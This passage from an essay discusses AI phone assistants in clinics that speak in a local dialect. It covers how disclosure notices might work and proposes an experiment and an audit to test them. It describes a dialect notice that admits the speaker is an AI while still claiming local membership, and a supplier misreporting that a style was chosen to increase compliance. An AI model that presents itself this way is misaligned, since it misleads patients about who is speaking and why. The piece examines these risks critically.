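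No published experiment appears to have tested whether explaining an AI's dialect, or saying who chose it, changes what people believe about the AI's conduct. The political experiment shows only that revealing a purpose can matter even when revealing an identity doesn't. Its participants learned of a hidden attempt to change their minds, which is more alarming than learning that a clinic wanted to be understood.

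A direct test would give patients the same assistant in dialect and in standard English, each with a different one of these notices. Researchers would ask patients whether they thought a local person was speaking and, separately, whether they expected the speaker to keep a secret. If the AI notice corrected only the belief about who was speaking, patients would no longer think they had reached a receptionist but would still expect more discretion from the dialect version than from the standard one.

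The wording of the notice could spoil its effect. "I'm an AI, love, but we're all from round here" discloses that the speaker is a machine but repeats the claim of membership. The notice also has to be understandable, and the Commission wants suppliers to take account of people with disabilities and to use simpler wording for those who find technology difficult. For someone who follows only a regional variety, that may mean giving the notice in that variety. The assistant can do this without saying "we", and can keep the notice to a sentence or two, with more detail for anyone who asks. A patient who rings about a blood test won't listen to a long explanation, and she would learn to ignore notices if she heard too many.

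Patients also have to take the explanation on trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a company can misreport its purpose, and recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. An auditor could ask the supplier for the instructions it gave the model and the results of any tests comparing styles. If the supplier chose the dialect only because patients accepted the most advice in it, a notice saying it was chosen to help them understand would be false.
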